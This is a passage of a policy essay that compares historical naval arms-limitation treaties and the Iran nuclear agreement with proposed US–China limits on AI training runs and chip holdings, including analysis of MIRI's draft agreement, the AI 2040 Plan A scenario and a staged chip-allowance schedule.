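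Britain could keep the Hood, although it was 6,200 tons over the new limit. Exempting existing ships helped Britain because it had already built a very large one, just as exempting existing AI models would help the United States.

### Cruisers had only a size limit

Cruisers were smaller warships that scouted for the battle fleet and attacked or protected merchant shipping. The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the total. According to Fanning, France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the ships it would need to fight them. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, settled for a limit on the size of each ship.

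Navies soon built cruisers up to the treaty limit. Most cruisers at the end of the First World War had displaced 3,000 to 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. In 1923 Japan began building four 10,000-ton cruisers and the British naval staff recommended seventeen, so the American navy's General Board asked for sixteen. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1931) credits the Washington conference with creating this type of cruiser.

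The treaty was not the only cause. Before the conference, Britain had laid down a 9,750-ton cruiser in 1917, and American planners had proposed ten 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920. Cruisers might well have grown past 10,000 tons if the treaty had not limited their size. Under the limit, navies competed to build more cruisers and to fit more speed, armour and firepower into each. AI labs under a per-run ceiling could likewise complete many runs of the permitted size and look for better algorithms.

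The United States, though the richest country, didn't win this competition at first. Congress authorised eight large cruisers but initially paid for only two. In the five years after the treaty, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. Greater capacity helps a country only if it is willing to pay to use it. American AI companies already buy chips on a huge scale without waiting for Congress, so the United States would probably exploit a per-run ceiling better than it exploited the cruiser rules.

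The size limit was also easy to cheat on. Japan declared its Nachi and Atago cruisers at 10,000 tons, but Hall writes that they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more. Foreign navies could count Japan's cruisers but couldn't weigh them. Inspectors of an AI agreement would have a similar problem, since chips are easier to count than the FLOP in a training run is to measure.

A conference in Geneva in 1927 tried to add a limit on total cruiser tonnage and failed. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, with a limit on their size, because it had long trade routes to protect. The United States wanted large cruisers that could cross the Pacific because it had few overseas bases. When total tonnage is fixed, a country that wants many ships prefers a low size limit, and one that wants powerful ships prefers a high one.

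### A total for cruisers, and Japan's objection

The three main naval powers agreed on totals for smaller warships in London in 1930. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* divided cruisers by the size of their guns and gave each country a tonnage for every category:

| Category | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan's share of the US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
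| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Separate categories let each country have more of the ships it valued. The United States got the most heavy cruisers and Britain the most light ones. Japan got almost exactly the 70% of American tonnage it wanted overall, but only 60% in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides considered essential. To soften this, the United States agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, so Japan would have about 72% of American heavy cruiser tonnage in 1935.

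Japan built up to its totals, while Britain and the United States stayed well below theirs in these categories until about 1934. Hall finds that Japan had more cruisers than the United States while the treaty lasted. A cap sets only a maximum, so the actual ratio depends on how much of its allowance each country uses.

The agreement still caused a political crisis in Tokyo. The navy's chief of staff, Kanji Kato, demanded a clear 70% in cruisers. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi answered that without a compromise Japan could face an arms race it would lose. Hamaguchi won with the emperor's support, but an attacker shot him soon afterwards and he later died of his wounds. Kato's faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions in the navy.

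By the next conference, in December 1935, Japan wanted the same upper limit on the total for all three countries. Davis (1936), who headed the American delegation, told a Senate committee in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that this meant replacing the 5-5-3 ratio with 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. For battleships, 3-3-3 would have required the United States and Britain to give up 210,000 tons each, and 5-5-5 would have let Japan add 210,000. He argued that equal fleets would make Japan superior because the countries had different needs. The United States had two oceans to guard, and its main Pacific base was thousands of miles from Japan.

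Japan left the conference on 15 January 1936. *Japan Withdraws*, a press report from that week, quotes a Japanese spokesman who blamed the other delegations' "adamant opposition" to a common limit.

A common ceiling on chip holdings would raise the same dispute, but the United States would have a weaker argument. Distance matters much less for chips than for fleets, because a data centre in Texas can train a model for use anywhere. Washington could say that its companies serve customers around the world, and Beijing could reply that China has about four times as many people as the United States.

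A freeze would also be much less equal than the naval ratios. Japan abandoned a system that allowed it 60 to 70% of the American total in most categories, while a 9 to 1 freeze would allow China 11%. Hamaguchi's argument resembles the case for China accepting a freeze, since in both cases the weaker country would probably fall further behind without limits. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, many Japanese concluded after the Second World War that the naval limits had been good for Japan. Japan left the treaties despite Hamaguchi's argument, and Beijing could reject a freeze for similar reasons of status even if it expected to lose the race.

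### Size limits without totals

After Japan left the negotiations, the United States, Britain and France signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* in March 1936. It kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships, banned new heavy cruisers until 1943 and limited new light cruisers to 8,000 tons. Each country had to announce its building programme every year and give four months' notice before starting a ship. The treaty set no national totals, because every power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue them.

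Size limits were easier to keep because they didn't rank the countries. A per-run ceiling would have the same advantage in negotiations with China. But Hall judges that the agreements of the later 1930s didn't change what their signatories built, because they banned only what those countries would not or could not have done anyway. The signatories also raised the limits to attract more members. Britain, for example, let the Soviet Union fit 16-inch guns to its battleships, although the treaty limit was 14 inches.

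Japan refused to accept even the size limits. In May 1936 it denied rumours that it was designing a giant battleship, then built the Yamato class, which Hall puts at 66,000 tons, nearly twice the limit. Japan couldn't expect to build as many ships as the United States, so it tried to compensate with bigger ones. China could similarly try to compensate for having fewer chips by pooling them in one enormous training run, which a per-run ceiling would prohibit. If there were no longer limits on totals, the ceiling could therefore take away the weaker country's best way to compete, even though it would restrict the stronger country more at first.

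The naval treaties never limited shipyards, so the United States always had a large reserve of capacity to build beyond the treaty limits. American leaders took Japan's departure calmly because they were confident of winning an arms race, and Congress had already approved more than a hundred new ships.

### Iran had limits on level, stockpile and centrifuges

The Iran agreement did limit production capacity. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to a few per cent for most power reactors or about 90% for a bomb. In 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, of which roughly 10,000 were running. For ten years, the agreement let Iran enrich uranium with only 5,060, all of an early design. For 15 years, Iran could enrich to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas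 that goes through the centrifuges.

The Obama administration estimated that these limits raised Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The calculation has the same form as the one for a training run:

breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ (centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

Enrichment work is measured in separative work units (SWU). Making enough 90% enriched uranium for one bomb, about 28 kg, takes roughly 5,400 SWU starting from natural uranium. Starting from uranium enriched to 3.67% takes only about 1,500 SWU, and starting from 20% takes about 290, because most of the work goes into removing the first large share of unwanted atoms. The table shows how the limits interact if each centrifuge does 0.9 SWU a year and preparation takes no time.

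| Highest enrichment allowed | Centrifuges | Stockpile | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 10,000 | No limit | 59 days |
| 3.67% | 5,060 | No limit | 117 days |
| 3.67% | 10,000 | 300 kg | 179 days |
| 3.67% | 5,060 | 300 kg | 354 days |
| 20% | 5,060 | 300 kg | 23 days |

Limiting only the enrichment level would have left Iran about two months from a bomb's worth of material. The centrifuge limit doubled that time and the stockpile limit tripled it, so together they extended it to about a year. But if Iran had been allowed to keep its 300 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, the breakout time would have been about three weeks despite the other two limits.

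In an AI agreement, a limit on the size of each training run corresponds to the enrichment limit, and a cap on chip holdings corresponds to the centrifuge limit. Trained models are the closest equivalent to a uranium stockpile, but they matter much less. Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes nearly three quarters of the work needed for a bomb, while training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes only a tenth of the computing needed for a 10^27 run. An AI agreement would therefore depend more on limiting chips than Iran's did on limiting centrifuges.

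Only Iran had to accept these limits. The United States and its partners gained time to respond to a breakout, while Iran got relief from sanctions and kept its right to enrich. Iran objected most to a permanent cut in capacity. In 2014 its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Iran would eventually need 190,000 SWU a year, about 20 times the capacity of its running centrifuges. Expiry dates made the lower capacity easier to accept, but critics in the United States and Israel attacked the agreement because of them. A temporary freeze on chips would probably attract the same criticism in Washington if China could expand quickly when the freeze ended.

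The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In July 2019 Iran exceeded the limit on its uranium stockpile and, within days, the limit on enrichment. It needed no new centrifuges to do either. A country could abandon a limit on single training runs just as quickly, because it would still have the chips. Exceeding a cap on national chip holdings would take longer if the country had to make or buy more chips first.

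### How ships and uranium differ from chips

Hall attributes the relative success of naval limits partly to the nature of warships, which countries couldn't easily hide, build quickly or convert from other uses. The 1930 treaty allowed three years to build each of the last American heavy cruisers, which gave rivals plenty of time to respond, whereas a prohibited training run could finish in weeks.

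Uranium enrichment also leaves physical evidence. In early 2023 inspectors in Iran found particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60%. A finished AI model contains no such evidence of how many FLOP were used to train it. The enrichment work needed to produce enough uranium for a bomb stays the same, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to train a dangerous model.

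The biggest difference between AI chips and the weapons these treaties limited is that the chips have mainly civilian uses. The 1922 treaty could cover civilian ships in a single article, which banned peacetime preparations to arm them, except for strengthening their decks to carry guns. A chip that serves chatbot users can train a model without any such conversion.

Civilian use also means that a cap on chips would cost companies revenue, whereas scrapping battleships saved taxpayers money. Fanning describes a common wish to save money as a main reason for the Washington conference, since the navy was the largest item in Japan's budget. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, naval limits lost much of their appeal in the 1930s, when governments came to see military spending as a way to revive their economies. A cap on chips would face that economic objection from the start, so in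 this respect the naval record probably makes one look easier to negotiate than it would be. A ceiling on each training run would cost companies less because they could keep using all their chips.

Countries outside an agreement could undermine either limit. Scher and colleagues expect that a US–China agreement without global enforcement would last only a couple of years before another country caught up. France and Italy stayed out of the 1930 totals, and their warship building threatened Britain, which had to protect its Mediterranean trade as well as its interests in Asia. A clause in the 1930 treaty let a country that felt threatened by an outsider exceed its total, and the other two parties could then increase theirs in proportion. Hall writes that Britain didn't use the clause against France and Italy because it feared upsetting its balance with the United States and Japan.

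## Agreements that combine both limits, and what each government could accept

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both the size of each battleship and each country's total tonnage. An AI agreement could similarly limit the size of every training run and cap each country's chips. Negotiators could use one limit to offset the other, because a low ceiling on runs would remove the American lead in run size, while a freeze on chip holdings would preserve the American lead in chips.

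The two governments would have to choose the levels carefully, because in some combinations both limits favour the same country. The table uses the running example, in which the United States starts with 9 million H100-equivalents and training runs of 10^27 FLOP, and China starts with 1 million H100-equivalents and training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

| Run ceiling (FLOP) | Limit on chips | Largest new runs at first | Compute ratio | Leads the United States keeps |
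|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Freeze | American ones 10 times as large | 9 to 1 | Both |
| 10^26 | Freeze | Equal | 9 to 1 | Chips only |
| 10^27 | 3 million each | American ones 10 times as large | 3 to 1, then 1 to 1 | Run size, until China catches up |
| 10^26 | 3 million each | Equal | 3 to 1, then 1 to 1 | Chips, until China fills its allowance |

The second and third packages both offer a trade. The Chinese government would prefer the second if it mainly feared America's most advanced model, and the third if it mainly feared falling behind economically.

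Each limit also covers a gap in the other. A freeze on chip holdings would not by itself prevent enormous training runs, and a ceiling on training runs would still let both countries keep adding chips, which would speed up a later breakout.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues combine a very low ceiling on training runs, 10^24 FLOP, with chip monitoring, controls on chip production and restrictions on research. Their draft has no national cap, but if the production controls let each country do little more than replace worn-out chips, the effect would be similar to freezing national chip holdings at a ratio of about 9 to 1.

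They acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. When the agreement took effect, the United States would keep its better existing models and have nine times as many chips to run them on, so it would mainly lose the chance to get further ahead.

Beijing could therefore object to the same package for the opposite reason. Chinese labs couldn't train models as good as the best existing American ones unless permitted runs became far more efficient, which the research restrictions aim to prevent. China would also have a ninth of America's computing power for as long as the halt lasted, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades.

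They argue to both governments that racing would be worse, because even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. The United States and China would also have equal standing, as the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and each could independently check the other's compliance. The argument against racing can persuade only a government that takes the danger about as seriously as they do. They acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet, so they have also drafted a staged version that would build up to the full agreement.

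### Plan A: shared algorithms and unequal chips

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a forecast, describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries slow AI development for much longer than they stop it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises a plan in which the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate about 98.5% of the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it for both countries at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to build safer ones. Astral Codex Ten describes the deal as an enforced tie, which would suit China because it is currently losing the race.

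The tie applies to models but not to chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, but that the deal "locks in a bit of a compute advantage" for it. He has no strong opinion about the ratio between the two countries' computing and would leave it to the negotiators. Total computing would keep growing, but a cap-and-trade system would limit each country's economic growth to one doubling a year.

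China would catch up mainly by reading American research. The project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would make companies publish nearly all their code, experiments and training methods, though they would keep their models' parameters and much of the training data secret. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on the newest models.

To protect the parameters, the plan would limit the data leaving each research site to about 1 megabyte per second. At that rate, copying a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take only about a month, assuming one byte per parameter. The protection therefore depends partly on someone noticing the copying, which is likely because the plan would also publish everything that left the site.

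The plan estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under three versions of the rules. About 67% would leak if companies published their research, 47% if researchers worked inside a secure site that released only redacted reports, and 14% if the researchers couldn't leave. The project calls these figures very rough. The first may be too high because companies could keep much of their data secret, and in Patel and Han's experiments better data accounted for about two thirds of the gain in training efficiency on a logarithmic scale. But outsiders could probably reproduce some of that data from the published code.

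The project expects the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose publication. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR staff member, agrees that the United States would have to give up much of its geopolitical lead over China. It predicts a more limited system of outside auditors instead.

Plan A lets chip stocks grow, so its collapse would be more dangerous than the collapse of a freeze. Kokotajlo suggests that a country one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be one month away by 2033. The plan would therefore let each country destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal. New chips could be designed to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, where the rival could seize them with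 less risk of a major war.

This threat might not weigh equally on both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China might gain from destroying everyone's new chips if its economy depended on them less. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately vulnerable data centres, unlike nuclear forces that can survive an attack, could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis.

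In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, some participants would restrict chips more and algorithms less. One, who worked on the scenario, would limit the supply of computing heavily and let algorithms improve, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years. Another argues that governments can control chips and factories because they are physical objects, but couldn't slow algorithmic progress by more than about half. The project would rather let computing grow, because a secret programme can use a leaked algorithm but can't easily get millions of chips.

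The choice also affects the balance between the countries. Tight limits on chips would preserve the 9 to 1 ratio, while unrestricted progress in algorithms would help whichever country could keep its discoveries secret. Under Plan A, the published algorithms would help China from the start, but the growing chip stocks would help China only if negotiators gave it a rising share of the chips.

### A staged agreement in the standing example

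Neither package sets a date by which China would have a particular share of the world's chips. Suppose instead that both countries immediately accept a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP on single training runs, and the United States freezes its holdings at 9 million chips. China's limit starts at 1 million and rises by 500,000 at the end of each year for four years. The ratio of American to Chinese limits then falls from 9:1 to 3:1 without either country scrapping any chips.

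The table assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power and that American labs triple their efficiency each year. The last two rows show how many days each country would need for a secret training run of 10^27 FLOP on a tenth of its chips, including 120 days of preparation.

| | At signing | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
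| Chinese limit (millions) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Compute ratio | 9 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| American research speed compared with China's | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| American lead in efficiency if no methods spread | None | 2.1 times | 4 times | 7 times | 12 times |
| Secret Chinese run (days) | 409 | 313 | 265 | 236 | 216 |
| Secret American run (days) | 152 | 152 | 152 | 152 | 152 |

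The United States makes its biggest concession at signing, when its largest permitted run shrinks tenfold and China's stays the same. In return, it gets a full inventory of China's chips and an immediate limit on their growth. China must declare its smuggled chips at the start. If its stock would otherwise have doubled every year, it has 1.5 million chips instead of 2 million after the first year, and the shortfall reaches 13 million after four years. China still gains on the United States every year, as its limit rises by 500,000 chips and the American research advantage shrinks.

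If, without an agreement, American holdings grew 2.5-fold a year and Chinese holdings doubled each year, the United States would have about 350 million H100-equivalents after four years and China 16 million, a ratio of 22 to 1. Under the staged agreement, the United States would give up 97% of that stock and China 81%, but China would end up much closer to the United States. Washington would therefore need a strong reason to want AI slowed before it accepted the agreement.

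The shift in chips would slow the growth of the American research lead only modestly. If no methods spread between the countries, American labs would have a tenfold lead in efficiency after about 3.7 years, compared with 3.1 years under a permanent freeze. Secrecy matters more. If 67% of the twelvefold lead leaked (on a logarithmic scale), as Plan A predicts when companies publish their research, only a 2.3-fold lead would remain. With the 14% leak from a sealed site, the lead would be 8.5-fold. An American negotiator who had to choose might therefore do better to concede chips than algorithmic secrets.

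China would still be exposed to an American breakout. If detection and response took 180 days, the United States could stop a secret Chinese run in any year, but China would be four weeks too late to stop an American one. To fix this by cutting chips alone, the United States would have to reduce its holdings to about 4.8 million. Breaking up large clusters would also work if it added four weeks to the time needed to prepare a run.

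As algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, permitted models would keep improving unless negotiators restricted research or lowered the ceiling, which would have to fall to about 1.2×10^24 FLOP by the end of the fourth year, almost as low as MIRI's. Better algorithms would also shorten the breakout times in the table, leaving little except the preparation.

China would need about 700,000 new H100-equivalents a year to fill its rising allowance, 500,000 for growth and 200,000 for replacements. That is less than the 1.1 million its factories were on course to make in 2026, but more than the 500,000 or so that Huawei could make without foreign high-bandwidth memory. If memory ran short, Washington could supply the missing chips and require them to have a switch that it controlled.

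Such switches could make the schedule reversible. If they covered only China's 2 million additional chips, disabling those chips would return the ratio to 9 to 1. If they covered every chip made after signing, including replacements, and both countries used them after four years, the United States would have 1.8 million working chips and China 200,000, which is also 9 to 1. The second version would give Beijing control over American chips too. But in both versions, China would return to its starting ratio if the agreement collapsed, so Beijing might doubt that it had gained anything.

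### Whether any terms would suit both governments

An agreement about chips alone is possible only if Beijing would accept the lowest ratio of American to Chinese chips that Washington would accept. If Washington insisted on at least 5 to 1 and Beijing refused anything above 3 to 1, more inspections would not make an agreement possible.

Plan A offers China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman argues that Washington would refuse these terms for the same reasons Beijing would like them. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz reports another commentator's similar view that China might accept equality with the United States but not a deal that enshrined American superiority. Mowshowitz agrees that, if so, there are probably no terms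 both could accept.

Friedman's argument is strongest if each government cares only about its position relative to the other. If both also expect an uncontrolled race to be dangerous, each can accept a somewhat worse position and still be better off. Mowshowitz makes this point, and adds that peace treaties often include concessions that looked impossible beforehand. The AI Futures Project's war games offer weak support. In about 100 games, players representing the two countries agreed several times to shut AI down, but usually after a dangerous system was already loose, and the players didn't have to answer to voters or a party as real leaders do.

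A combined agreement also gives the governments more to trade. Washington might accept equal limits on training runs if it kept more chips, even though it would refuse equality in both. Letting the ratio of American to Chinese chips fall over time could also help if the governments disagree about timing. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate its own research by the end of 2028 and suspects that China's leaders think time is on their side. An American government that expected automation that soon would care most about the early years, when the ratio is still high, while China would care most about the final ratio.

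But a Chinese government that expected its position to improve might see no need for a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies, and doubts that an American lead of perhaps eight months in AI would convince Beijing that it needed an invasive agreement. One Plan A author replied that the country falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the United States would want one more. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is currently less likely than China to want one, because it is ahead.

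Writing after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to slow AI on terms that put it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten "throttling" to push China towards a mutual deal. A threat to restrict trade in computing could work because Chinese companies still depend on foreign technology. By ChinaTalk's count, more than a third of the computing power they can use is in rented data centres abroad.

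A threat makes refusing a deal worse for China, but it doesn't make second place more acceptable. Japan left the naval treaties even though its former prime minister had warned that it would lose an arms race. Kokotajlo also thinks that export controls have probably made cooperation less likely, partly because smuggling may leave Beijing unable to locate all its chips and therefore unable to prove that it is complying. The staged agreement addresses the objection about permanence more directly, but only partly, because it still ends at 3 to 1. Washington could combine it with a threat by offering the rising allowance first and tightening controls only if China refused.

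Parrack argues that the United States can slow down and still keep its research ahead of China's, because it has more chips. This counters the fear that any pause would give China the lead, but it holds only if the United States keeps both its extra chips and its secrets. The argument therefore supports a freeze much better than it supports Plan A's published algorithms or MIRI's ban on research. It also gives some support to the staged agreement, under which American research would still run at 1.7 times China's speed after four years. That is not far below Parrack's estimate of 1.9 times for a leading American lab compared with a Chinese one today.

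Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should start with domestic rules, such as requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing to serve customers, and negotiate with China only if Chinese labs race ahead. Before giving up anything it couldn't take back, Washington would learn whether it could slow down without losing too much ground to China. The disadvantage is that Washington would already have made a concession it could have traded for one from China.

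Even if the two governments agreed on a ratio, they would need a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for leaving disagreements to bargaining between the two presidents, and suggests that any procedure acceptable to one country would probably be unacceptable to the other. The staged agreement has the same weakness at every step. If the United States alone decided whether China had earned its next 500,000 chips, it could delay the increase forever. If both had to agree that a violation had occurred, China could block the finding. It would be fairer to make each increase automatic and let either country suspend it for a fixed period while outside arbitrators examined the evidence, but neither government has shown any wish to let outsiders decide.

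Beijing would also have to believe that the United States would honour the agreement in the fourth year, after a presidential election. According to Friedman, Plan A puts the chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. At a constant yearly risk, that implies about a 23% chance within four years. China would receive its last increase only at the end of those four years, while the United States would make its main concession on the first day. Each could therefore fear that the other would leave the agreement after making its gains.

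Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, joint tests for specific dangerous capabilities, and inspections of declared civilian data centres, with some relief from export controls in return. Each government would learn how the other behaves under inspection, and would lose little if the arrangement failed. These steps wouldn't slow AI much by themselves, so they make most sense for a government that thinks it has several years to spare.

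### What the governments did in 2026

AI was on the agenda when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, but the main subjects were trade, Taiwan and Iran, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). The column describes an exchange in which its writer reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

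American policy was becoming more restrictive at the time. Fudan University in Shanghai notes that before the meeting, the White House accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. A House committee also advanced the MATCH Act, which would bring allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with America's.

The two governments arranged a dialogue on AI for September and a follow-up for November. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to use the September meeting to discuss slowing frontier development, define urgent safety concerns and share research. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is more sceptical, saying that Beijing has long wanted such a dialogue but has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments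 on AI safety. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected a pause.

None of these talks is about caps on computing. Neither government has publicly proposed a ceiling on training runs that would apply to both countries, or a ratio between their chip holdings. The computing limit Washington introduced in November, a rule on remote access to advanced chips, restricts Chinese companies but does not cap American chip holdings.
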